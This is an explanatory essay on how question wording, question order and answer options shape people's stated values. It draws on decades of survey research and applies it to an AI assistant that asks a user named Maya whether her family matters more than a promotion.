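# Can an AI assistant test a user's stated values by varying how it asks?

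## The problem: a question about values can create its own answer

AI assistants increasingly carry out tasks for their users, such as drafting letters, keeping a calendar and booking travel. To do this well, an assistant needs some idea of what the user wants, and when a request seems to conflict with something the user said earlier, the obvious move is to ask. But decades of survey research on people's opinions and values have found that the answer often depends on how the interviewer asks. An assistant that asks a user about her values faces the same difficulty, with the added complication that it will act on her answer.

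Suppose a user named Maya tells an assistant that she misses evenings with her daughter, and later in the conversation asks it to draft her acceptance of a promotion. Before drafting it, the assistant asks whether family time matters more to her than advancement, and she says yes.

Maya's yes has at least three possible explanations. She may have decided long ago, after some thought, that her family comes before her career. In that case she is reporting a prior endorsement, a value she stood behind before the question. Or she may have ranked the two for the first time while answering, based on whatever the question brought to mind (most likely her daughter, whom she had mentioned minutes before). This would be a constructed answer. Or she may have no view on the comparison and say yes because it is the quickest polite way back to the letter. Survey researchers call this kind of answer a non-attitude.

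The assistant sees the same "yes" in every case, but the right next step differs. If Maya has long put her family first, a draft that accepts the job on condition of fixed hours follows a value she already holds. If she formed that ranking on the spot, the same draft acts on a view that the assistant helped to produce. If it had asked whether she was ready for the step she had worked towards, she might have said yes to that too, and the plain acceptance would have gone out. If her "yes" doesn't reflect any view, her original request is still the best evidence of what she wants. An assistant with a memory may also store a mistaken "family over career" as a fact about Maya and apply it to later job offers.

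### Wanting and endorsing

Maya wants both the promotion and the evenings, so endorsing has to mean something more than wanting. The usual starting point is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 distinction between first-order desires and second-order volitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to lead to action. Frankfurt gives the example of an unwilling addict, who craves a drug and takes it while wanting not to act on the craving.

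Not every desire about a desire is a second-order volition. A summary titled *Frankfurt's Theory* describes a psychologist treating addicts who might want to feel the desire for drugs, so that she can understand her patients, without wanting to take any. Frankfurt called a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. It can have conflicting desires, but it has no preference about which one it acts on.

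For Maya, the distinction is between how strongly she wants something and whether she wants that desire to decide what she does. She may want the promotion more strongly than her evenings, but the assistant needs to know which of the two she wants to decide the matter. If it asks which "matters more to you", she could be answering either question. Frankfurt's view changed after 1971. The philosopher Scanlon observes that the later articles are about whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of her higher-order wants rather than others, which allows for Maya to be divided about those wants too. The simpler distinction is enough for most purposes, though it does not settle whether an endorsement is a stored state that the assistant could find by asking.

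### Where an answer comes from

The evidence for non-attitudes came from asking the same people the same question more than once. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used three interviews with the same American voters, held about two years apart. On a typical policy question, about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gradual changes of mind could not explain the switching, because people's first answers predicted their third answers at least as well as their second answers did. If opinions had been drifting, the second answers should have predicted the third better.

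Converse proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people hold a perfectly stable opinion on an issue and the rest answer as if they were flipping a coin. Under this model, the thirteen in twenty who answered consistently would include six people with a fixed view and seven of the other fourteen, whose answers matched by chance. The model fitted one question almost perfectly, on whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions less well, and Converse accepted that a small number of people had really changed their minds on those.

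People who guess can still give consistent answers, so consistency alone doesn't show conviction. Someone who chooses between two answers by flipping a coin has a one in four chance of giving the same answer three times in a row. Converse could estimate how many people in his stable group were guessing, but he couldn't identify them. He did find a sign of real opinion in the open-ended parts of the interview, where some people raised a topic themselves. Their answers to the set questions on that topic were substantially steadier. Maya raised her daughter's evenings unprompted, so it seems unlikely that she has no attitude to family time, but she may never have weighed it against a promotion.

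People who have plenty of thoughts on a matter may also lack a ready answer. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed studies in which people responded in systematically different ways to equivalent methods of asking for a preference. In one study, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, participants considered two bets, in chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Each bet is worth nine chips on average. When asked to choose, participants split about evenly. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put the higher price on the long shot, and so did 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

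Slovic favours the explanation that asking people for a price directs their attention to amounts of money, while asking them to choose makes them look for a reason, such as a good chance of winning. When the prizes were things like a restaurant dinner or a week's cinema pass instead of money, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Economists who set out to discredit the finding kept reproducing it. The reversals disappeared only in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, and Maya's chat about her job will have none of these.

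Slovic concluded from this and related work that people often construct their preferences while someone is eliciting them, especially when the choice is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. His examples include jobs and careers. Simon et al. (2008) describe the same literature similarly, writing that people are often unsure what they prefer, hold inconsistent preferences and change them while deciding.

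Betting casino chips is very different from choosing a career, and people may have firmer views about their children than about bets. Another experiment in Slovic's review is closer to Maya's case. Participants compared cleaner air with an upgraded computer. They tended to choose the clean air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% did both. The experimenters had predicted this because they thought that choosing brings reasons to mind, and that the reasons for clean air are nobler. The assistant also asks Maya to choose, and most people would find "family" easier to defend.

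Slovic also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about doctors who explain the options and then leave the decision to the patient. If the patient's preference forms during that conversation, the doctor is helping to construct it, whether or not she means to. MacLean thought she should do so consciously and without dominating the patient, but he had no simple rule for how. The assistant is in much the same position with Maya.

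It remains to say what people construct their answers from. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, start from what they call considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue over the other. Their model has three axioms:

- Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues.
- They answer a question by averaging across the considerations that are salient at that moment.
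- Which considerations become salient is partly a matter of chance, though recent thoughts have a better chance than old ones.

Suppose that 80% of Maya's considerations favour family, and that she bases each answer on one drawn at random. She will side with family 80% of the time, but any two of her answers will agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). If she instead goes by the majority of three draws, agreement rises to about 81%, which is why the model predicts steadier answers from people who have given an issue more thought. Her underlying balance of considerations stays the same in both cases. Answers in real surveys also vary considerably. In the 1980 interviews that Zaller and Feldman cite, only about half of the respondents gave the same answer six months later, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

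The person answering may not notice any conflict in their own views. One respondent, a teacher, emphatically favoured more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and never mentioned schools. The teacher showed no sign of conflict in either interview. This was fairly typical, since mixed feelings within one interview hardly predicted whether a person would change sides by the next. So even if Maya firmly says yes, she may have reasons for saying no that did not come up.

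Zaller and Feldman tested whether reflection, which should bring more of those reasons to mind, makes people's answers more stable. They randomly assigned some respondents to answer policy questions in the usual way and then report what had gone through their minds. The others first talked through what the main phrases in each question meant to them, then answered. These "stop-and-think" prompts favored no side, and they brought out more ambivalence: roughly 75% of people showed some, compared with 36% to 48% in the other group. But their answers were no more stable a month later. Among the least politically aware, they were less stable, with a correlation between the two answers on job guarantees of 0.45, compared with 0.68 for people who had answered in the usual way.

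The comparison is confounded because only the group that answered in the usual way had an explicit option to say that the issue did not interest them. Many of the less aware took it, which probably left that group with people whose answers were steadier. In a separate test, the prompts also made highly aware respondents' answers more consistent with their general ideology. Still, Zaller and Feldman take seriously an explanation from the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues, who found that asking people for the reasons behind an attitude makes the stated attitude a worse predictor. People asked for reasons draw too heavily on what they can put into words and neglect what they feel. An assistant that invites Maya to reflect may therefore change which considerations she uses without bringing her closer to what she endorsed beforehand.

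Zaller and Feldman take a position between Converse and the political scientist Christopher Achen, who held that people have stable true attitudes which vague survey questions blur. They agree with Converse that vague questions are only part of the problem, but they reject his view that unstable answers are guesses, because an unstable answer can still rest on real considerations. On their account, Maya may have constructed her yes entirely from things she cares about. This instability is less of a problem for pollsters, who measure the public as a whole. If 55% of the public approve of a president, the public leans his way on balance, even though a somewhat different 55% will say so next month. The assistant is about to write Maya's letter and has only her answer, so it can't rely on changes in different people's answers balancing out.

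One proposal is that the assistant ask again in other words. In a wording-robustness check, it would give Maya differently framed versions of one question and see whether her answer stays the same. A frame is any feature of the question that does not bear on which answer is right for her. The assistant might ask whether advancement matters more than family time, reversing the comparison, or leave out the daughter, though writing versions that differ only in frame takes some skill. Survey researchers use a similar method. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that a question about hourly pay has a true answer that someone could in principle look up elsewhere, whereas a question of opinion does not. For opinions, researchers therefore rely mainly on split-ballot experiments, in which they give comparable groups of people different versions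 of a question and compare the answers for consistency. The method is attractive for an assistant because it has no record of Maya's endorsements to consult, but it can ask her another question, which takes her only a few seconds to answer. If the mention of family produced her yes, a version with a different emphasis should change her answer, and if she endorsed that ranking all along, she should give it again however the assistant asks.

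## Changing the words of a question

This reasoning works only if the assistant asks Maya the same question in each version. Survey researchers have been rewording questions for more than eighty years, and they still find it hard to predict which changes will matter, or even to tell whether two versions mean the same thing.

Survey researchers usually test the effect of wording with a split-ballot experiment. The researcher first decides which answers to her two versions of a question correspond, since "no" to one might count as "yes" to the other. She then randomly assigns each person in her sample to one version. *Forbid Or Allow?*, a CBS News column by Frankovic, lists some easy ways to do this, such as flipping a coin or going by whether the last digit of a phone number is odd or even. Finally, the researcher compares the two sets of answers. Because the groups were assigned at random,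 they should hold similar opinions, so any difference too large to be due to chance comes from the wording.

Each person has an answer she would give to each version of the question, but the researcher hears only one of them. The gap between the two percentages estimates the share of people who would switch in one direction minus the share who would switch in the other. A gap of 10 points might mean that 10% of people would switch and no one else would, or that 30% would switch one way and 20% the other. Many people might switch even if the gap is zero. So the experiment can show that wording affects the public's answers without showing whether it would affect Maya's. Kalton and Schuman point out that it also usually can't show which version is better.

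### Forbidding and not allowing

Donald Rugg published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1941. Half of his American sample answered the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half answered the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". The results showed that 75% of people would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them, even though forbidding something means not allowing it.

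About 1,300 people answered each version of the question, "allow" and "forbid", according to Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh in *Hoe makkelijk is een niet moeilijke tekst?* For simple random samples of that size, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so luck is not a plausible explanation for a 21-point gap. If every answer is treated as a yes or a no, 75% of people would not allow the speeches and 46% would not forbid them. Those shares add up to 121%, so at least 21% of people would have switched sides with the wording by saying no to both questions. The share saying no to both could be as high as 46%, if some other people would have said yes to both.

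Research on wording largely lapsed after the 1940s, until Schuman and Presser (1977) took it up again with national samples in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*. Their experiments in the 1970s included comparisons of "forbid" and "allow". They found that changing a word's tone could also alter the apparent relationship between people's answers and their education. This makes it less safe to assume that wording affects every group equally, as pollsters often do when they distrust overall percentages and compare groups instead.

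Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, repeated the experiment in December 1983 and found an overall difference of 18.6 points. Their figures work out at about 37% who would not allow the speeches and 19% who would forbid them. Americans had apparently become much more tolerant of such speeches since Rugg's day, yet the gap between the two wordings had barely changed. It was smaller, at 10.7 points, when they ran the experiment again in April 1984 with a five-point answer scale. (They were mainly interested in whether firm attitudes resist changes of wording, which is a separate matter.)

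The gap does not always appear. In the 1989 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, 32% said that the law should not allow marriages between blacks and whites, but only 19% said that it should forbid them. When the same survey asked about a speech by an "admitted communist", the corresponding figures were 35% and 34%. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) reports that Holleman's 1999 meta-analysis of forbid/allow experiments found a large average effect, but with so much variation that some experiments will show the reverse.

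Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, proposed that the people who refuse both to forbid and to allow the speeches are those who don't much care. They don't want to forbid the speeches, but they won't endorse allowing them either, so they say no to whichever question they get. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this account. Krosnick and Schuman describe a closely related version, in which not allowing something seems milder than forbidding it, so people who are only moderately against the speeches say no to both questions.

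Rugg's figures can be explained without anyone changing their mind when the verb changes. The people most hostile to the speeches would say yes to forbidding them, the most welcoming would say yes to allowing them, and those in between would say no to both. If nobody would have said yes to both, the figures put 54% of people in the hostile group, 25% in the welcoming group and 21% in between.

Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, tested whether "forbid" questions and "allow" questions measure the same attitude. The correlations between people's answers, in one experiment on environmental issues and another on ethnic groups, showed that they do. The verb changed how people expressed similar attitudes on the answer scale. Holleman's later paper, *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006), concludes that the two questions are equally valid.

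Suppose a user says no when asked whether her assistant should be allowed to decline invitations for her, and later says no when asked whether it should be forbidden to. She probably has a mild view that she couldn't comfortably express in answer to either question. An assistant that scored her answers as a contradiction might decide that she had no real view.

Other pairs of opposites are less predictable than "forbid" and "allow". Kamoen and her co-authors ran twelve split-ballot experiments in which Dutch readers rated a text using pairs such as "personal" and "impersonal". For five of the thirteen pairs, they found an effect that held up across the experiments. People rated a text as about 0.59 points more personal, on a roughly seven-point scale, when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was. For the other eight pairs, they could not establish a general effect,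 and even for the five, the results varied enough that a new study might find no effect.

### When a new label changes the subject

People seem to think about the same thing whether a question says "forbid" or "allow", but they report it differently. Some other changes of wording make them think about something else. Since 1984, the General Social Survey has randomly varied the wording of a set of questions on whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. Rasinski analysed the first three years in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*. In 1985, 65.2% of people said the country was spending too little on "assistance to the poor", but only 19.8% said so about "welfare". The next year, the figures were 62.8% and 23.1%.

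Researchers had usually explained wording effects as a kind of persuasion, in which a loaded phrase pushes people who have no firm view. Rasinski argued that even small changes can shift what a question means. He adopted his colleague Tom Smith's explanation that "welfare" reminds people of wasteful programmes and undeserving recipients, while "the poor" reminds them of people in need. Rasinski admitted that he had not shown this directly and suggested asking people to describe their thinking after they answered.

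*Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) found that the gap has lasted. Across fifteen surveys and about 29,300 people, the average difference between the two labels was 43.7 points, and it never fell below 38. The average difference between "foreign aid" and "assistance to other countries" was less than one point, even though "foreign aid" also has a bad name with some voters. So even someone who knows the language well can't predict the size of an effect from the words alone.

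It is debatable whether "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" refer to the same thing. The Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?* treats both as descriptions of government programmes for low-income families. If that is right, anyone who would answer the two questions differently is being inconsistent. But a voter who thinks the existing programmes are badly run can consistently want the government to spend more on helping the poor and less on welfare. Rasinski's reading seems better for such voters, though we can't tell how many there are from the split-ballot percentages alone.

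### The equivalence problem

An assistant that checks Maya's answer by rewording the question needs two versions that are close enough for the same answer to be right, but different enough that an answer she constructed on the spot could change. If the versions differ in meaning, she may be right to answer them differently, and the assistant learns nothing from the change about whether she had a settled view. If they are nearly identical, whatever led her to say yes the first time will probably do so again, so a second yes adds very little evidence.

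The size of an effect is a poor guide to what has changed in a question, so the assistant can't find such pairs by looking for wordings that move people's answers. Krosnick and Schuman also report five experiments on a law requiring a police permit to buy a gun. Some people just said whether they favoured the law, while others also heard the objection that it might interfere too much with citizens' right to own guns. The objection adds a reason that the plain question doesn't mention, yet it changed answers by only 0.7 to 8.2 points. Swapping "allow" for "forbid" adds no new reason but had a larger effect.

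A more useful test looks at what the two versions mean, in three steps:

1. Work out what each answer commits the person to. If someone with a settled, well-informed view could answer the two versions differently without contradicting herself, they are separate questions and do not belong in the same check.
2. List every reason, fact and consequence that each version mentions or takes for granted. If one list has something that the other lacks, the variation adds a consideration.
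3. If the lists match, compare the order, tone and strength of the wording. If one version puts a different side in the foreground, the variation shifts the emphasis. If not, it keeps the meaning.

The survey experiments come out as follows.

| Pair of wordings | Result of the test | Difference in answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Favor" and "favor or oppose" a gun-permit law | Keeps the meaning | Almost none |
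| "Not allow" and "forbid" speeches against democracy | Shifts the emphasis | 21 points (Rugg), 18.6 points (1983) |
| Gun-permit law without and with the objection about rights | Adds a consideration | 0.7 to 8.2 points |
| "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" | Separate questions, for at least some people | 43.7 points on average |

"Forbid" and "allow" are a borderline case. In law, the government allows whatever it doesn't forbid, so nobody can consistently oppose both forbidding and allowing something. But if "allow" suggests approval, as Frankovic thinks it might, a person can consistently want the government neither to approve of the speeches nor to ban them. The test can't remove this kind of doubt, but the assistant must say where the doubt lies when using it.

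### Four versions of Maya's question

Suppose the question Maya said yes to was "Does time with your family matter more to you than advancing in your career?" Here are four others the assistant might put to her:

- "Is time with your family more important to you than advancing in your career?"
- "Does advancing in your career matter more to you than time with your family?"
- "You said you miss evenings with your daughter. Does time with your family matter more to you than advancing in your career?"
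- "Would you turn down this promotion to keep your evenings free?"

Replacing "matter more" with "more important" keeps the meaning. If Maya changed her answer, that would strongly suggest that she had no settled ranking or had misread one of the questions. But she will almost certainly say yes again, so the assistant will learn little.

Reversing the comparison shifts the emphasis to career, and if Maya agrees with the question now, she is putting career ahead of her family. She should say no if she meant her first answer, and a yes would contradict it. But a no is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who cares equally about both would also say no, much as people in the middle say no to both forbidding and allowing. Maya might also say no because "family" is still the easier answer to defend.

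The reminder about her daughter repeats Maya's own remark, so it tells her nothing new, but it makes one reason for saying yes more likely to come to mind. Such reminders do not always change people's answers. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) added or changed the framing of survey questions in four issue areas, and support shifted in two. If the assistant uses the reminder, it should also try a version that mentions something Maya has said in favour of the promotion. If she gives whichever answer the reminder supports, she is probably forming her answer as she responds. If she says yes both times, she has at least kept her answer after being reminded of a reason against it, which merely rewording the question could not show.

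Asking Maya whether she would turn down the promotion fails the first step. She can sincerely put her family first and still take the job, because the hours may be manageable or the extra money may pay for a house nearer her daughter's school. Answering yes to the original question and no to this one would therefore be consistent. Similarly, *Does support for redistribution mean what we think it means* finds that answers to a standard survey question about whether government should reduce income differences reflect something much more abstract than support for particular policies. The question about the promotion may well be the most useful one the assistant could ask for the letter, but it can't serve as a check on her answer about family and career.

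A language model could write all four of these questions quickly, but it could make mistakes that are hard to notice. For example, it might replace "advancing in your career" with "getting ahead" or "ambition" as if they were synonyms, though "ambition" can suggest selfishness. A model has no more reason than anyone else to be sure whether a pair of labels will behave like "foreign aid" or like "welfare".

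Warm verbs can also skew the answer, as when an assistant trying to be kind asks a user about "protecting" time with her family. Rasinski found that "protecting Social Security" drew more support than plain "Social Security". In 1986, 48.2% of respondents said too little was being spent on "solving the problems of big cities", compared with 17.7% for "assistance to big cities". "Solving" implies that the effort will succeed, and few people would object to that.

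The model might also add a claim that Maya never made, such as "given that the new job will mean longer hours". The General Social Survey's standard question on crime has this flaw, because it refers to "halting the rising crime rate" whether or not crime is rising. The alternative wording, "law enforcement", removes the claim but changes the subject, since people may think about police officers and parking tickets. Support for spending was 10.2 points higher on average with the "rising crime rate" wording, though the gap shrank in later surveys. Smith suggests that more people may have noticed that crime was falling, but he could not test this.

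A model that carefully avoids all these mistakes may produce near copies of the original question, which reveal little about the user's values. It also has to track what each answer means. If it reverses a comparison and then counts yes to both versions as agreement, it will report a contradiction as a settled value.

Writing down what yes and no would mean before asking guards against the scoring mistake. To check for the other problems, the company behind the assistant could use the survey researchers' method and randomly give thousands of users one version or the other. A large gap between the two groups' answers would suggest that the pair of questions needs another look. A small gap would offer only limited reassurance, because users who switch towards family could cancel out users who switch towards career, and Maya could be one of the users who switch.

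## Changing the order of questions and the answers on offer

An assistant can change Maya's answer without rewording its question, by asking her something else first or by giving her different answers to choose from. Survey researchers have experimented with both and have had more trouble with order. In *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, Smith called order effects probably the least developed part of survey research, even after more than forty years of study.

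### Which question comes first

The best-known example is a pair of questions about abortion. One asks whether a pregnant woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she is married and does not want any more children. The other asks whether a pregnant woman should be able to get one if there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. In a 1979 American survey, 60.7% said yes to the question about not wanting more children when it came first, but 48.1% did when it came after the birth-defect question. The share saying yes to the birth-defect question barely changed with the order (84% and 83%). The influence of an earlier question or answer on the same person's later answer is called carryover.

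That survey had only about 300 people, but the result has held up well. Krosnick and Schuman report gaps of 9.4 to 24.1 points in four runs of the experiment from 1979 to 1983. Stark, Silber and colleagues repeated it in twelve countries between 2013 and 2015 (*Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, 2018). Support for the woman who wants no more children fell in every country except Japan, and in Germany it fell by about 21 points.

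Researchers have proposed two explanations. People who have just answered about birth defects may assume that the next question is about other reasons, so they imagine a woman who has no birth defect to worry about. Or the birth defect may make wanting no more children look like a weak reason by comparison, as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one. Both explanations assume that people find the birth defect a better reason for an abortion. But in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, support for abortion was about equal in the two cases when each question was asked first, and support in the no-more-children case still fell by 3.4 to 10.7 points when it came second. The two explanations therefore cannot fully explain the effect there.

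Something similar could happen to Maya. If the assistant first asks whether she would leave work for a medical emergency involving her daughter, an ordinary evening at home may then seem a weak reason to hold back her career. Unrelated conversation between the two questions might reduce this effect. Kalton and Schuman describe early results in which the abortion effect seemed to disappear when other questions came between the pair, though they wanted to see this replicated.

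### When an earlier question supplies a reason

Not every order effect is a mistake. In March 1983, Krosnick and Schuman found that support for letting Japan restrict imports of American goods was 26.9 points higher among people who had just been asked whether the United States should be allowed to restrict imports of Japanese goods. A similar experiment in 1948 asked whether the United States should let in Communist news reporters. Of those asked this first, 37% said yes, compared with 73% of those who had first considered whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters.

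Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig explained such results in 1983 by a norm of evenhandedness. A person asked only about Japan thinks about Japan. If she is first asked about her own country's right to restrict imports, she notices that fairness requires the same rule for both countries. If she accepts that norm, the first question has reminded her of something that matters by her own standards, and her second answer takes more of her beliefs into account. It would be odd to call that answer a distortion just because the reminder changed it.

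Stark and colleagues tested this explanation with questions about whether labor unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money to influence elections. They reasoned that people can even up their answers only if they would otherwise favor one side. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, people's answers to the first question they got were more favorable to unions, and support for businesses rose by about four to six points when that question came second. In Denmark and Taiwan, first answers were more favorable to businesses, and support for unions rose when that question came second. In Germany, Norway and Sweden, people had no clear preference and the order made no difference. Most of these people answered online, with no interviewer to impress, which makes it less likely that they merely wanted to look fair.

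People who reason this way can still reach different answers depending on which question comes first. Being evenhanded means treating unions and businesses alike, but that could mean allowing both or neither. In the original 1947 experiment, support for businesses rose from 13.3% to 23.6% when people had answered about unions first. Support for unions fell from 23.2% to 16.3% when they had answered about businesses first. Trying to be fair apparently made some people more permissive and others stricter.

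The same could be true of Maya if her husband had also been offered a promotion. If the assistant asks about him first and she says he should take it, she may decide that she is entitled to take hers. If it asks about her first and she puts the family ahead, she may expect him to do the same. In both cases she applies the same principle, that both parents should be held to the same standard, but she hasn't settled how much either should give up. An assistant that compared only her answers about her own promotion might wrongly conclude that she had no real values on the matter.

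### The order of the answers

The order of the answers within a question can also matter. In late 1982, Krosnick and Schuman asked Americans whether the country's oil would be used up in about 15 years or whether there would still be plenty in 25 years. Based on their figures, about 15% chose "used up" when the interviewer read that answer first, and about 28% did when it came last. The gap was 9.5 points when they repeated the experiment the next year.

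Moving the answer "stay as it is now" in a question about divorce law also changed responses by 7 or 8 points, even though people probably hold their views on family life more firmly than a guess about oil, which is not a value.

Kalton and Schuman found no dependable rule about which position in a list of answers gets chosen more often. People reading a list seem slightly more likely to choose the first answer. People listening to an interviewer chose the last one more often in some experiments, but in others the order made almost no difference. An assistant therefore can't correct for the order by taking a few points off whichever answer it gave first. The direction of any error may depend on whether Maya reads the answers or hears them.

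### Yes, no and the other side

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In one experiment that Kalton and Schuman describe, 59.6% of people agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. Other people heard the opposite statement, that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and only 43.2% disagreed. If the other 56.8% agreed, at least 16% of people would have agreed with both statements, even though the two contradict each other.

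A forced-choice question avoids acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, by asking people to pick a side. In February 1975, about 56% of Krosnick and Schuman's respondents agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions, but only about 41% chose individuals when asked which of the two was more to blame. In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) cite more than five decades of research documenting acquiescence as a possible reason to prefer questions whose answers name the thing being measured, such as how important something is.

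Maya's original question, "Does time with your family matter more to you than advancing in your career?", has the same weakness as an agree/disagree statement. She can say yes without thinking much about her career. "Which matters more to you, time with your family or advancing in your career?" gives her nothing to agree with, but the assistant now has to decide which to mention first.

The new version is also balanced, meaning that it includes both sides. "Do you favor this law?" is unbalanced. Adding words such as "or not" makes it minimally balanced, and spelling out the opposing view makes it fully balanced. A question can go further and give a reason for that view.

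It is not entirely clear whether lighter forms of balance, such as adding a token alternative, change people's answers. In one early experiment, 38.3% of respondents favored a law requiring people to lower the heat in their homes during a serious fuel shortage. Adding "or do you oppose such a law?" to the question cut this to 29.4%. But according to Kalton and Schuman, most comparisons between one-sided questions and questions with a token alternative have found only small differences.

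In 1951, the survey writer Stanley Payne advised question writers to spell out the negative side, in case "or not" was too weak to give it a fair hearing. Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues tested this in *Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced Attitude Questions* (2005), using two national telephone polls about whether the American government was doing enough to protect citizens' rights during the war on terrorism. In the first poll, 67.4% said the government was doing enough when the question used the short form ("is or is not doing enough"), and 66.5% did when it stated both views in full. In the second poll, the figures were 64.2% and 63.6%. Answers to the two forms also predicted answers to related questions about equally well, so the longer form did not seem to measure opinion more accurately.

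Liu and Cho (2016), in *Web survey experiments on fully balanced, minimally balanced and unbalanced rating scales*, went further and included one-sided questions. They compared four forms of 16 questions and found a significant difference on only one, about whether people regularly follow the news, which is about what chance would produce with that many comparisons. A few of the questions asked about things like gender or owning a smartphone, where phrasing was unlikely to matter much, but none of the 11 questions about opinions and beliefs showed a significant difference.

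An assistant should be careful about relying on this result. Liu and Cho point out that a web survey shows both answers on the screen even when the question mentions only one side. A chat assistant often asks its question without listing the answers, so Maya may see only the side that the question names. The assistant could easily list both.

Giving a reason for the other side tends to have a stronger effect. The objection about citizens' rights in Krosnick and Schuman's gun-permit question moved answers by up to 8.2 points. In their similar experiments on compulsory union membership, a counterargument moved answers by about 6 to 12 points. These effects are modest, about the size of the one in the fuel-shortage experiment, but a counterargument also makes the question a different one. Adding "Or does advancing in your career matter more?" to Maya's question names the alternative, while adding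 "Or would you regret giving up something you have worked for?" gives her a reason to choose it.

### People in the middle and people with no view

A question can be balanced and still leave out the answer a person would have given. Krosnick and Schuman asked whether penalties for using marijuana should be more strict or less strict than they were. About 10% of people volunteered that the penalties should stay the same. When the question offered "about the same as they are now", about 23% chose it. In other experiments that Kalton and Schuman review, offering a middle answer raised its share by 10 to 49 points.

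In some experiments, these people came equally from both sides, so leaving out the middle answer did not affect which side was ahead. They did not split equally in two of the three experiments that Kalton and his colleagues ran with three-point scales. The split hardly matters for Maya, because if she values her family and her career equally, a question that allows only two answers makes her report a ranking she does not have.

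"Don't know" is a different answer from the middle one. Schuman and Presser asked people about two proposed laws that hardly anyone would have heard of, and 30% gave an opinion anyway. An explicit "no opinion" option reduced this to 10% or less. Across a range of issues, first asking people whether they had an opinion typically raised the share of "don't knows" by 20 to 25 percentage points. Among those who still gave an opinion, the balance was usually much the same as before.

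These results are a good reason to let Maya say that she has no settled view, because a polite yes from someone with no view looks just like a real one. But even with that option, up to a tenth of the people in Schuman and Presser's experiment gave opinions on laws they had probably never heard of. Shaeffer and colleagues also note that people choose "don't know" more often late in a long questionnaire, so the answer can mean that someone is tired.

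A list of answers can also suggest things that people would not have thought of themselves. When an interviewer showed people a card with five things they might want from a job, 17.2% chose chances for advancement. When people answered in their own words, only 1.8% mentioned promotion, and nearly 60% gave answers that were not on the card, such as pleasant work or good conditions. Those who chose advancement from the card may have sincerely cared about it, even if they wouldn't have thought to mention it. Still, Maya might not have described her situation as family against career if the assistant hadn't done so first.

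### Counterbalancing

Researchers deal with order effects by counterbalancing, or varying the order of questions or answers so that no single answer benefits overall. With two questions, A and B, half the sample gets A first and the other half gets B first. Full crossing uses every possible order, but the number of orders grows quickly, from 6 for three questions to 24 for four and 120 for five.

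A Latin square uses only as many orders as there are questions, and each question appears once in each position. For four questions, the orders could be ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. In this square, each question also comes immediately after each of the others exactly once. In the simpler square ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC, B directly follows A in three of the four orders. If carryover mostly happens between neighboring questions, as it may with abortion, the simpler square would leave much of it in place.

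Counterbalancing spreads out carryover but doesn't remove it. In the 1947 experiment on unions and businesses, unions led by 9.9 points when only the answers to whichever question came first were compared. Averaging over both orders shrinks that lead to 1.3 points, because people's answers to the first question pulled their answers to the second closer to them. Anyone who looked only at the average would think the public was almost indifferent between the two.

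Researchers can vary several features of a question at once. Maya's question could say "matters more" or "is more important", mention family first or career first, and include or leave out an option for people who have not decided. Two wordings, two orders and two sets of options make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. With 1,600 people, a researcher could give each version to 200 of them, and each person would answer only once. She could then compare the two wordings using everyone's answers, with 800 people per wording, and do the same for the orders and the options. She could also check whether, for example, the order matters more when people can't say that they are undecided.

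Maya is only one person, so the eight versions can't be divided among several people. She can answer only one of them fresh, and every later answer may depend on what she has already said. Eight versions also have 40,320 possible orders. Even a Latin square, which uses only eight of those orders, would need eight people, each answering all eight versions. The assistant could choose one version at random for each user to avoid nudging them all in the same direction, but the version Maya got could still influence her.

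### Maya's question with balanced answers

Since the assistant can't average out these effects for one person, it should start with a question that avoids as many of them as possible. It could ask:

"When time with your family and advancing in your career conflict, which matters more to you?"

- Time with my family
- Advancing in my career
- Both matter about equally
- I have not settled this
- Something else (in your own words)

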